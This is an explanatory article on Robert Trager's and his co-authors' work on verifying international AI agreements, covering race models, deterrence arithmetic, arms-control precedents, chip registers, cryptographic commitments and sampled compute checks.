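# Robert Trager on verifying compliance with international AI agreements

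## Why Trager thinks AI agreements need verification

Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies how states govern new and dangerous technologies, thinks states will limit their own development of artificial intelligence only if they can check that their rivals do the same. He co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford and leads work on international governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He was previously a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles.

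Two long reports cover this in detail. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which Trager, Harack and colleagues published in September 2023, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify how states regulate AI. *Verification for International AI Governance*, which Harack, Trager and colleagues published in July 2025, examined which agreements states could check and what tools they could use. The 2025 report has 27 authors, who do not necessarily all agree with every claim in it, according to a note on its first page.

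That report defines verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement assess whether the others are complying. The state trying to show that it complies is the Prover, and the state or institution assessing the claim is the Verifier. In a treaty between two rivals, each side may have to play both roles. Unilateral verification requires no help from the other side and uses methods such as studying satellite images or gathering intelligence. Cooperative verification requires the other side's participation, through means such as inspections or shared data.

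Much of the technical discussion concerns compute, meaning the specialized chips used to train and run AI models and the processing those chips supply. States can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips perform. Size is a rough guide to danger. In *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?* (2024), an interview with the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, Trager said people turned to it "because they didn't have anything better, frankly."

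### Checking a system that somebody else controls

Trager discussed verification of compliance in a segment of *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* (2023), an interview with the Future of Life Institute. Trager made the case for it most concisely in a short talk, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025), which the AI safety organization FAR.AI posted that May. Trager begins the talk by noting that "verification" has two meanings.

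Computer scientists use "verification" to mean checking whether a system they control was built correctly and has the properties they intended. In the sense used for international agreements, someone else runs the system and tries to signal to the Verifier that it has those properties. This involves all the same technical problems and adds new ones, because the operator may have reasons to mislead and the Verifier has only partial information. For example, a company that wants to know how much compute its latest model used can read its own logs, but a foreign government has to obtain the logs, check that nobody altered them, and consider whether there is an undisclosed data center.

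Trager wants work on verification both within countries and between them. Within a country, companies that rent out compute could act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do in finance. Between countries, remote checking would support agreements about how much safety each side gives up for performance.

### How competition uses up a safety advance

Trager's main argument in the talk begins with the observation that safety and performance sometimes conflict. A developer who spends another six months testing a system makes it safer but launches it later. A curve showing the greatest safety attainable at each level of performance would slope downward, and competition determines where along it developers end up.

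Suppose someone discovers and shares a way to make AI systems safer at every level of performance. A developer could keep performance the same and take the entire gain as safety. But the discovery also allows more performance at the old level of risk, and a developer that holds performance steady loses ground if its rivals increase theirs. So they all increase performance and lose part of the safety gain. Trager thinks verification might prevent this, "if we can be sure that the other actors are doing something similar."

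The argument needs a step that the talk doesn't spell out. Seeing a rival hold back does not by itself remove the temptation to overtake it. The rivals must first agree, formally or tacitly, on where on the curve to stop, and have some reason to keep to that agreement. Verification makes such an agreement credible.

This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks once an activity becomes safer. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the group Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the argument with Trager, compares it to seatbelts and bicycle helmets. In those cases the added risk-taking offsets only part of the safety benefit, but competition can cancel the benefit entirely. The exception is a race whose developers care so little about safety that they already operate near the limit of attainable performance. A safety advance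 then reduces risk because they have little room to take more. Small advances reduce risk least reliably when developers are already fairly careful.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe had worked out a version for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary paper on races for risky technologies. In their model, two states compete to be first to deploy a technology that brings a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which rises by chance over time, and each can see the other's level. In every period, both states choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy the most capable version they know how to build. A state that knows enough can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More capable versions are more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can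 deploy it without risking a disaster.

The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is the "enmity" between the two and lies between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both −1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. The case for restraint depends heavily on this assumption.

One of the paper's worked cases shows how safety research can backfire. Enmity is low (e = 0.3) and one state leads by a level. The quantity that varies is the chance of disaster each time a state deploys the most capable version it can:

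- Above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither state gains by abandoning alone) in which both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys the safer version.
- Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most capable version they have.

A safety advance that cuts the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent thus moves the race out of its cautious equilibrium. In a calculation using the paper's other settings, the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent after the advance.

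The size of that jump is surely due in part to the model having only three levels, so a state cannot become slightly bolder. Modeling Cooperation consider an outright increase in risk highly unlikely in practice for the model behind the web app. It is safer to conclude that the benefit shrinks. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful. Where enmity is high, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, in which case making those versions safer helps. They also find that a hostile state that is behind but has a decent chance of winning will cut corners, and may become more careful if it catches up.

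The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* does not include verification. Each state knows how advanced its rival is, and nobody signs or breaks an agreement. The paper also considers only strategies that depend on the current positions in the race, which excludes punishing a rival for its earlier actions. It comes nearest to Trager's later conclusion in a footnote, which reports that when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate, states will forgo the riskier choices if and only if they expect the other side to do so. Verification could supply that expectation. The paper therefore supports the premise of the 2025 talk, that competition can offset safety gains, but the remedy needs further argument.

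### How much detection is enough

Part of that further argument comes from the theory of repeated games. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Cooperation can survive if the players expect to meet again and each can tell when the other has defected. Harack and colleagues use this to explain three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring states that expect to be caught, and letting honest states show that they are honest.

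A small example with invented numbers shows the deterrent at work. Mutual restraint pays each state 3. A state that cheats undetected gets 4. If its rival catches it, the agreement collapses into a race that pays 1. Let the other side comply, and let d be the probability of catching a cheat. Cheating then yields on average

4(1 − d) + 1·d = 4 − 3d.

A state does better by showing restraint when 3 > 4 − 3d, that is, when d exceeds one third. The Verifier can therefore miss more than half of all violations and still deter them. So imperfect verification can be worth having even against the kind of state Harack and colleagues assume, one that will cheat whenever it can get away with it.

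The threshold rises with the payoff from undetected cheating. If that payoff were 10, as it might be for a technology that decides a contest between great powers, d would have to exceed 7/9, or about 78 percent. False alarms also raise the threshold. If the Verifier wrongly accuses a complying state one time in five and the race follows, the expected payoff from restraint falls to 2.6, and d must exceed 47 percent in the original example.

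Besides deterring violations, verification affects whether states sign an agreement at all. In a February 2024 Just Security podcast interview, *How Should the World Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, Trager compared AI with nuclear weapons. People usually know when a nuclear weapon goes off, but a state that uses an autonomous weapon can say that a human was in control, and a state running a restricted AI system can say that it was some other system. If violations are hard to see, governments will expect others to violate the agreement and deny it, so they will refuse to sign.

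To express this worry with the same invented numbers, suppose a state gets −10 if it complies while its rival cheats undetected. With no detection, signing and complying is better than racing only if the state thinks the chance that its rival will cheat is below about 15 percent. If the Verifier catches cheating nine times in ten, the state can accept a chance of nearly 65 percent, so good verification makes an agreement possible between states that trust each other very little.

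### What detection cannot do alone

Everything above assumes that a state caught cheating suffers for it. If the victim only protests and the cheat keeps its payoff of 4, no probability of detection, d, is high enough to deter cheating. If a response follows only half the time, d must exceed two thirds. If a response follows less than a third of the time, even certain detection won't deter cheating. Harack and colleagues accept that states need enforcement as well as verification, but their report concentrates on verification.

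Trager suggested some responses in the 2024 interview. Developers and compute providers would report large training runs to an international body, which could combine the reports and detect when someone had split a run across countries to stay under a limit. He compared this to rules against money laundering. Providers could then deny compute to developers without the right permissions, and states could restrict trade with countries that broke the rules. Whether a government would do this to a powerful rival, or to its own leading company, depends on political will, and increasing d would not settle it.

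Timing matters just as much, because inspectors have to detect a violation while it is still in preparation. In the repeated game, a state that cheats gains for one round and suffers in the next. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a successful deployment or a disaster ends the race, so there may be no next round in which to retaliate. Harack and colleagues put more emphasis on controlling how AI systems are made, and the chips needed to make them, than on controlling how they are used. They also observe that fast detection and response can sustain cooperation even among fairly impatient states. That is a reason to prefer checks on hardware and training, though a state that can turn a hidden advance into a decisive lead within weeks would be hard to catch in time under any inspection schedule.

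The example also treats a state as a single decision-maker that knows d and weighs its average payoff. Governments misjudge their chances of being caught, and a leader who fears falling behind may accept a bad gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The response to the opponent's past choices is encouraging for verification, because people who answer a rival's conduct in kind need to see that conduct. The effect of being behind suggests that a laggard may cut corners even when it sees its rival behaving well. The participants were individuals in a stylized game, and a cabinet with intelligence agencies and domestic critics may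 act differently.

The effect of verification may also depend on what the Verifier reveals. Theory gives some support to openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a mutual slowdown. Trager's own work gives more mixed results. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modeled what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close slash safety to win. On balance, public information was less dangerous than private information, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

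An inspection that confirms a state's compliance but also reveals how good its models are could provoke the race it was meant to prevent. Proving compliance can also expose military secrets, so the 2025 report looks for checks that disclose as little else as possible.

Trager told Just Security that he knew of no convincing case in which major powers had limited their development of a technology for which they had no military substitute. In the terms of the example, the reward for undetected cheating on an advanced AI agreement may be closer to 10 than to 4.

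## What Trager and his co-authors take from arms control

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, models two rivals, one of which can arm in secret. In the model, the two can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal only whether that state is arming. In practice, an inspector who visits a military base to look for forbidden missiles also learns about the base's defenses. The openness that proves compliance can therefore weaken the inspected state, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

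### When openness prevents a deal

In the model, the rival rewards the other state for not arming and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. Suppose a secret arms program has a chance λ of succeeding in any one period, and the rival has a chance τ of noticing a program that has not yet succeeded. The program costs k. G is how much better off the state would be with the new arms than under punishment, S is the largest reward the rival can afford to offer, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight the state gives to the next period. The state complies if

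δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Satellites and spies provide some chance of detection without the state's help. If that chance is enough to deter cheating, the rivals can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the state has to let inspectors in, which raises τ but may help the rival in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, the rival would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more access than the state can safely give, no deal is possible.

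The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse when other secrets are kept near what the inspectors came to see. AI has both problems. The same data center can run commercial products and military programs, and Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. They call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

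### Warships and missiles

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any under construction. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but governments thought such violations hardly mattered.

The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so outsiders could not tell what a factory was for without going inside. Coe and Vaynman found in cabinet papers that Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen. If France had learned this, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

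Harack and colleagues treat the naval treaties as the extreme case, in which nobody can hide a violation and states can verify compliance without cooperation. Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on battleships but easier than limits on aircraft factories. Satellites can show roughly how large a data center is, but not what its chips are computing.

A common objection is that software is harder to observe than missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for controlling it. Missile silos are easy to recognize, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Harack and colleagues reply that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider methods of checking data without revealing it, and that powerful AI needs far more equipment than most software. By their 2025 estimate, a cyber weapon might require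 a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, while even a middling AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train. Their reply is strongest for the largest training runs and weakens as better algorithms get more capability out of each chip.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, is a more encouraging precedent. Earlier nuclear agreements had relied on unilateral verification, but these missiles traveled on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either.

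In the second round the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides understood that this system could miss some violations. Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but he judged the treaty's provisions good enough.

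Harack and colleagues conclude that new ways of checking compliance can make more agreements possible. Their proposals for AI follow the same principle as the factory sensor, which checked one thing and revealed little else. But technology was only one reason the Soviet leadership accepted inspections. The leadership had also decided that its military was resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so it no longer thought them very dangerous.

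### Iraq and the IAEA

In Iraq the trade-off helped cause a war. The government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Most disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both protected him and concealed weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and that the 2003 invasion would not have happened.

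Iraq also changed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Until 1991 its inspectors mostly visited sites that states had declared. The Gulf War exposed a large undeclared program, and the agency began to use more intelligence from member governments. An AI inspectorate would need such help, because confirming what a state has declared is much easier than establishing that it has left nothing out. But a government may withhold evidence of cheating to protect its source, and the accused state may suspect the inspectors of working for the governments that brief them.

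The IAEA cannot punish violators. Its board of member states refers cases to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the board did not report Iran to the Council until February 2006, after years of diplomatic argument. With a delay like that, an AI agreement could not stop a training run that lasts a few months.

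The nuclear system also offers states something in return for accepting limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promotes peaceful nuclear cooperation, which the IAEA supports through a technical program. Stafford and Trager argued for a similar exchange in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), in which states share knowledge of a dangerous technology in return for restraint. In the race models by Trager and his co-authors, catching up can make a hostile state more careful, but a close race can lead both sides to cut back on safety. The state that shares therefore needs a way to check that the other is holding back, and it cannot take back knowledge as it might take back reactor fuel.

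### Whether rivals need to be equals

If dangerous technologies always led states to accept strict checks, AI's risks might be enough to produce a well-verified treaty. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this idea on 31 arms control agreements during a two-day research event organized by Uppsala University in April 2026. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features, including how deeply inspectors could look and whether inspections happened automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions:

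| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear arms) | 58.69 |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arms) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well, since several powers negotiated it and the nuclear limits applied only to Iran. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure how much checking a treaty provides for, not how well it works. The naval treaties would score very low. And the data cannot include agreements that states never made because the necessary inspections were too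 dangerous.

Still, symmetry may be hard to achieve in AI. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) warns that a big enough lead might bring a lasting monopoly. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A state that expected to win the AI race outright would have no such reason to let its rival monitor it.

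Harack and colleagues offer a partial answer from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a state close to an overwhelming weapon may have reason to give it up, because a desperate enemy might attack first. Even the leader then has something to gain from restraint, provided it takes the threat of attack seriously. Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them, so that each gets warning of the other's progress. This too requires both to think that a small lead will not last.

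### Which AI agreements states could check

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and judge whether states could verify an example of each. They give two examples of regulation because the prospects for verifying them differ so much.

| Family and example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge: share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
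| Transfer resources: share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources: work toward a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies: detect and respond to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate: rules on data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate: rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers face political limits because the sender has to accept some risk. A state that receives knowledge or chips can't easily prove that nobody will copy them, resell them or use them for weapons. The recipient may also distrust the sender. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal, Pakistani officials worried that the technology might let the Americans disable the weapons.

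Pooling is easier because a joint institution normally shows its members how it spends their contributions. States have done this even where vital interests were at stake, as in the European Coal and Steel Community. The favorable rating covers only the pooling. Some proposals would put the most dangerous AI research into a single joint project and ban it everywhere else, and states would need a way to verify that ban.

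Rules on computation cannot be verified today because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work, and outsiders cannot reliably tell which. The five-year forecast assumes that states install hardware that records what the chips do and build a neutral data center to check the records. The forecast is an expert judgment about equipment that mostly does not exist yet, but Harack and colleagues made it under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread a training run across many small data centers.

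An emergency system would need the same view into computations, plus a way to stop them. A rival could use a shared off switch to disable a state's AI in wartime. Giving states a veto over its use would reduce that danger but might prevent anyone from ever using it. That is why this family gets only a "maybe" after five years.

Weapons are even harder to verify, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. Even if an inspector confirmed that a drone carried an approved AI model, its owner could install another the next day. A rule that a drone's onboard AI must not fire its weapon could also be evaded, since a remote computer could send the command. Recording each weapon's actions for later review needs less new technology, but the records would reveal how the army fights unless a computer could check them without showing them to anyone.

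### What negotiators would have to decide

One decision is how much certainty to require. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but as Daley points out, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

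Harack and colleagues imagine a verification system that works perfectly but covers only 80 percent of a state's computing hardware. Whether the remaining 20 percent matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They would probably worry more about secret violations of an agreement on advanced AI. Negotiators could cover the newest chips first and add older ones later, or combine several independent checks to be more certain of compliance.

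Daley fears a vicious circle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. Better technology may not help, because an AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in a laboratory's records may also work out the laboratory's research schedule. Harack and colleagues propose letting both sides examine the code for each check and releasing only the result. That protects the records, though a rival could still combine many results with satellite images and other intelligence. The circle is not inevitable, since in the INF talks a narrower check with known gaps made agreement easier.

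Negotiators must also decide how long checks may lag behind the activity. The Prover usually wants a delay, since old information is less useful to an enemy, and the Verifier wants an answer before a violation does harm. A cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a record without revealing it, lets the Prover hand over proof at once and reveal the record later. Delayed disclosure would suit a review of past military operations, but it is much less suitable for a large training run, because the developer may have finished the model and copied it by the time the Verifier discovers a violation.

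Human inspectors can notice things that an automated test would miss, but they will remember any secrets they see, and there are too many chips to inspect by hand regularly. Harack and colleagues suggest using people mainly to inspect buildings and equipment and to settle disputes that automated checks cannot resolve. In a dispute, a person could study secret data inside a sealed facility and report only whether it complied. The most sensitive cases might require that person to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think is unworkable in most situations.

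A host government can seize equipment on its territory, so Harack and colleagues favor a neutral country for the facility that checks secret data. States could go further and gradually move some of their own chips to neutral territory. A state that left the agreement would then risk losing those chips, which would make its promise to stay more believable but also give its generals a reason to oppose the deal.

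## Tracking chips and checking what they compute

Harack and colleagues base their main proposals on chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms. A state can show inspectors a data set, but it can hardly prove that nobody kept a copy. Researchers carry algorithms in their heads, so limiting algorithms would mean monitoring people. Inspectors can count chips, and chips are very hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips.

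A treaty would still have to say which chips it covers. The most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, but including them would subject a very large number of devices to inspection. Leaving them out is easier to defend if the treaty concerns only the largest AI systems, because scattered gaming processors are a poor substitute for specialized chips in those systems.

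### A register of chips

In 2023 Trager and colleagues recommended that states explore a register of AI chip owners, with a unique hardware ID for each chip. Later agreements could use the register as an inventory, though it would not enforce anything by itself.

Each chip needs an identity that its owner cannot fake or move to another chip. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, contain a secret cryptographic key that can identify them over the internet. Harack and colleagues see serious open questions about how secure such keys are. If occasional updates are enough, inspectors could mark chips with adhesive glitter and photograph it, because its random pattern is hard to copy.

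The register could also record where chips are. A server would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometers from the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location.

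Armed forces would object to revealing where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could take public responsibility for a chip without disclosing its location. They also sketch a more speculative option, in which both sides inspect a small data center inside a shipping container before the military moves it to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

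Within a country, cloud companies that rent out chips could supply some of the same information, acting as the intermediaries that Trager compares to banks. Heim and colleagues examined this role in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper from Trager's institute. Harack and colleagues, citing that paper, note that aggregate usage data can be used to estimate accurately how much compute a customer used. These data reveal much less about what the customer was doing, even when the customer has nothing to hide.

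The comparison with banks does not hold between rival states. A regulator can rely on a bank because the bank is separate from its customers and answers to the regulator's laws. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes as a worst case that a government and all its domestic companies conspire against the Verifier. A cloud company's report would then be no more reliable than the government's word. A military that runs its own data centers has no cloud company to report on it.

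### What a chip count can prove

Suppose an agreement requires a license for any training run above 10^24 FLOP. As an illustration, take 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate. Together the chips perform

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

They reach 10^24 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A state with only 100 such chips would need more than nine months.

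A reliable chip count therefore gives an upper limit on what a state can train by a given date. It does not show whether the 1,000 chips spent the month training one large model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers' questions. The limit also becomes less informative as algorithms improve. If developers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, the same chips can produce in three days a model that used to take a month.

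The count does help with a method that Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting." Because chip time is finite, every hour a state can account for leaves less for a secret project. The run in the illustration takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner must account for more than 90 percent of them to rule out the run. With 100,000 chips, the owner must account for more than 99 percent. To account for an hour, the owner must prove what the chip did during it.

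### Designing for the worst case

Harack and colleagues want checks that still work if circumstances turn out badly, so they make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread a training run across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking too.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, making a given amount of compute much more powerful.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
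- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

Checks that rely on spotting enormous buildings fail if training is scattered across sites, and foreign inspectors can't be allowed to read the records if the work is secret. The assumptions are less pessimistic about politics and engineering. The five-year forecast requires serious effort, and it also requires states to secure data centers far better than anyone does now. Harack and colleagues wrote that, in 2025, no civilian AI data center was thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

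Verification hardware can go on the AI chip or somewhere else. A feature on the chip is close to the computation and hard for an ordinary smuggler to alter. But a new feature requires new chips, which would take several years to design, produce and install in large numbers. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part.

The rival state would then want proof that the new chip had no hidden functions. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying it. Inspectors would learn little about the other chips by destroying a sample, because nobody can prove that two chips are identical. They could watch the chips being made, but they would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

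Off-chip hardware, such as a device attached to a network cable, can be much simpler. The two states could jointly make it using older manufacturing methods, or check finished devices whose features are large enough to image. It can also monitor AI chips that the Verifier does not trust, including older models. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and deploy narrow-purpose devices of this kind with as little as several months of focused effort. A complete verification system would take longer.

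### One check from start to finish

Suppose an agreement forbids training AI models on data about making biological weapons. Engineers from both sides first inspect the Prover's data center. They confirm what equipment it contains and how the parts connect, and install cameras and sensors that would reveal tampering. Harack and colleagues expect few secrets to leak at this stage, because visitors see mainly racks, cables and the building's layout.

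While the model trains, hardware in the data center makes cryptographic commitments to the code, training data and results. It uses a hash function, which turns data into a short string that changes if any character of the data changes. The Verifier receives the strings and the Prover keeps the data.

Later the Prover sends the true data, encrypted, to the neutral data center that the two sides built together. Computers there decrypt it, recalculate the strings and compare them with those the Verifier already holds. If the Prover has altered or replaced a file, the strings will not match.

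The Verifier's test then runs on the true data. The test might search the training data for forbidden material or include questions for the finished model. The Verifier keeps the test's contents secret because a developer who knew the questions could prepare the model for them. Both sides learn the result, and the facility deletes the data.

The secret test worries the Prover, who can review the code that runs it but not all of its contents. The test's owner might say it looks for biological data when it is designed to learn something else. Harack and colleagues recommend research on ways to show that a secret test does what its owner declares, though they accept that these may never be perfect. Restricting the output to a simple verdict also limits what the test could reveal if its owner lied about its purpose.

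In one variant, hardware encrypts the finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the Verifier releases its key only after the model passes the check. The Prover cannot use the model until then, which would solve much of the problem of late detection. But this would also let one government block another from using a very expensive model, so negotiators would have to agree on when the Verifier may refuse to release its key.

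The scheme can enforce only rules that a computer program can test. It also cannot, on its own, verify models that use the internet while they work, because outside tools let data in and out. This is a serious gap, since many AI systems now work this way.

### Two ways to produce the commitments

Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing. The chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of what code it has loaded, and both sides can check that statement remotely. The chip can then commit to the data it uses and the results it produces. This method could spread quickly because the hardware is already on sale, but older chips lack the feature. Nvidia also did not design the version on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, which are a concern here because the attacker could own the building that houses the chips and have the resources of a state.

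The other method puts devices on the data center's network, where they produce commitments to passing traffic. Chips working on the same model exchange so much data that recording all of it is impractical, so Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring what enters and leaves each group of chips. In 2025 they did not know whether existing equipment could do this in a way both states would trust, or how much it would cost. They also note that a device can record a message without revealing its full meaning, so a Prover might hide information in ordinary-looking traffic.

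Researchers have since worked out the network method in more detail. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting network taps, which copy passing traffic, on every data cable between a group of chips and the outside world. The two sides would not need a processor they both trust. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. Taps on internal traffic would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably have to record random samples.

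States could use both methods at once, so that a Prover who defeated one would still have to defeat the other. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the neutral data center unnecessary, because the Prover could use them to prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But they are still very slow. In one test that Cankaya reports, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a mid-sized language model had processed 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, as claimed.

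### How many records to check

The Verifier does not have to examine everything. In Cankaya's system overview, the Verifier picks committed records at random and the Prover must produce the data behind them. If a fraction p of the records is false, and a check always exposes a false record, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of records are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding one, however many records there are. But the number of checks needed to find a forbidden run of fixed size depends on the size of the chip stock. The table applies the formula to the 10^24 FLOP run, with each check covering one chip-hour in a 30-day month.

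| Chips monitored | Run's share of all chip-hours | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.96% | about 310 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.096% | about 3,100 |

These numbers are small enough for an automated system, and deterrence may require even fewer checks. If a one-third chance of being caught deters cheating, as in the simplest repeated-game example, about 40 checks would be enough for 100,000 chips. But the formula only covers cheating that leaves a false record for the Verifier to sample, and a secret data center leaves no such record.

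To check a record, a computer runs the declared computation again and compares the outputs. Tiny rounding differences between runs can make the outputs differ even when the record is accurate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these differences exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes a design that doesn't require an exact match. The Verifier instead measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output. Better predictions leave less room to smuggle out the results of forbidden work.

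### Could it work within a few years?

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology, finding that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone can use them. They still think states could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure no one removed them. They could also restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to send out text but too little for the groups to train a large model together. The inspectors would not need access to the developer's code, but a government would have to admit them.

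In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They argue that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance alone, but that a determined state could probably get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

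Methods that rely on people could start soonest, so states that need verification quickly might have to begin with them, even though Harack and colleagues trust the evidence from these methods least. Harack and colleagues do not think such methods can verify an agreement on their own, because a government can staff a secret project with loyal employees and keep witnesses away from inspectors.

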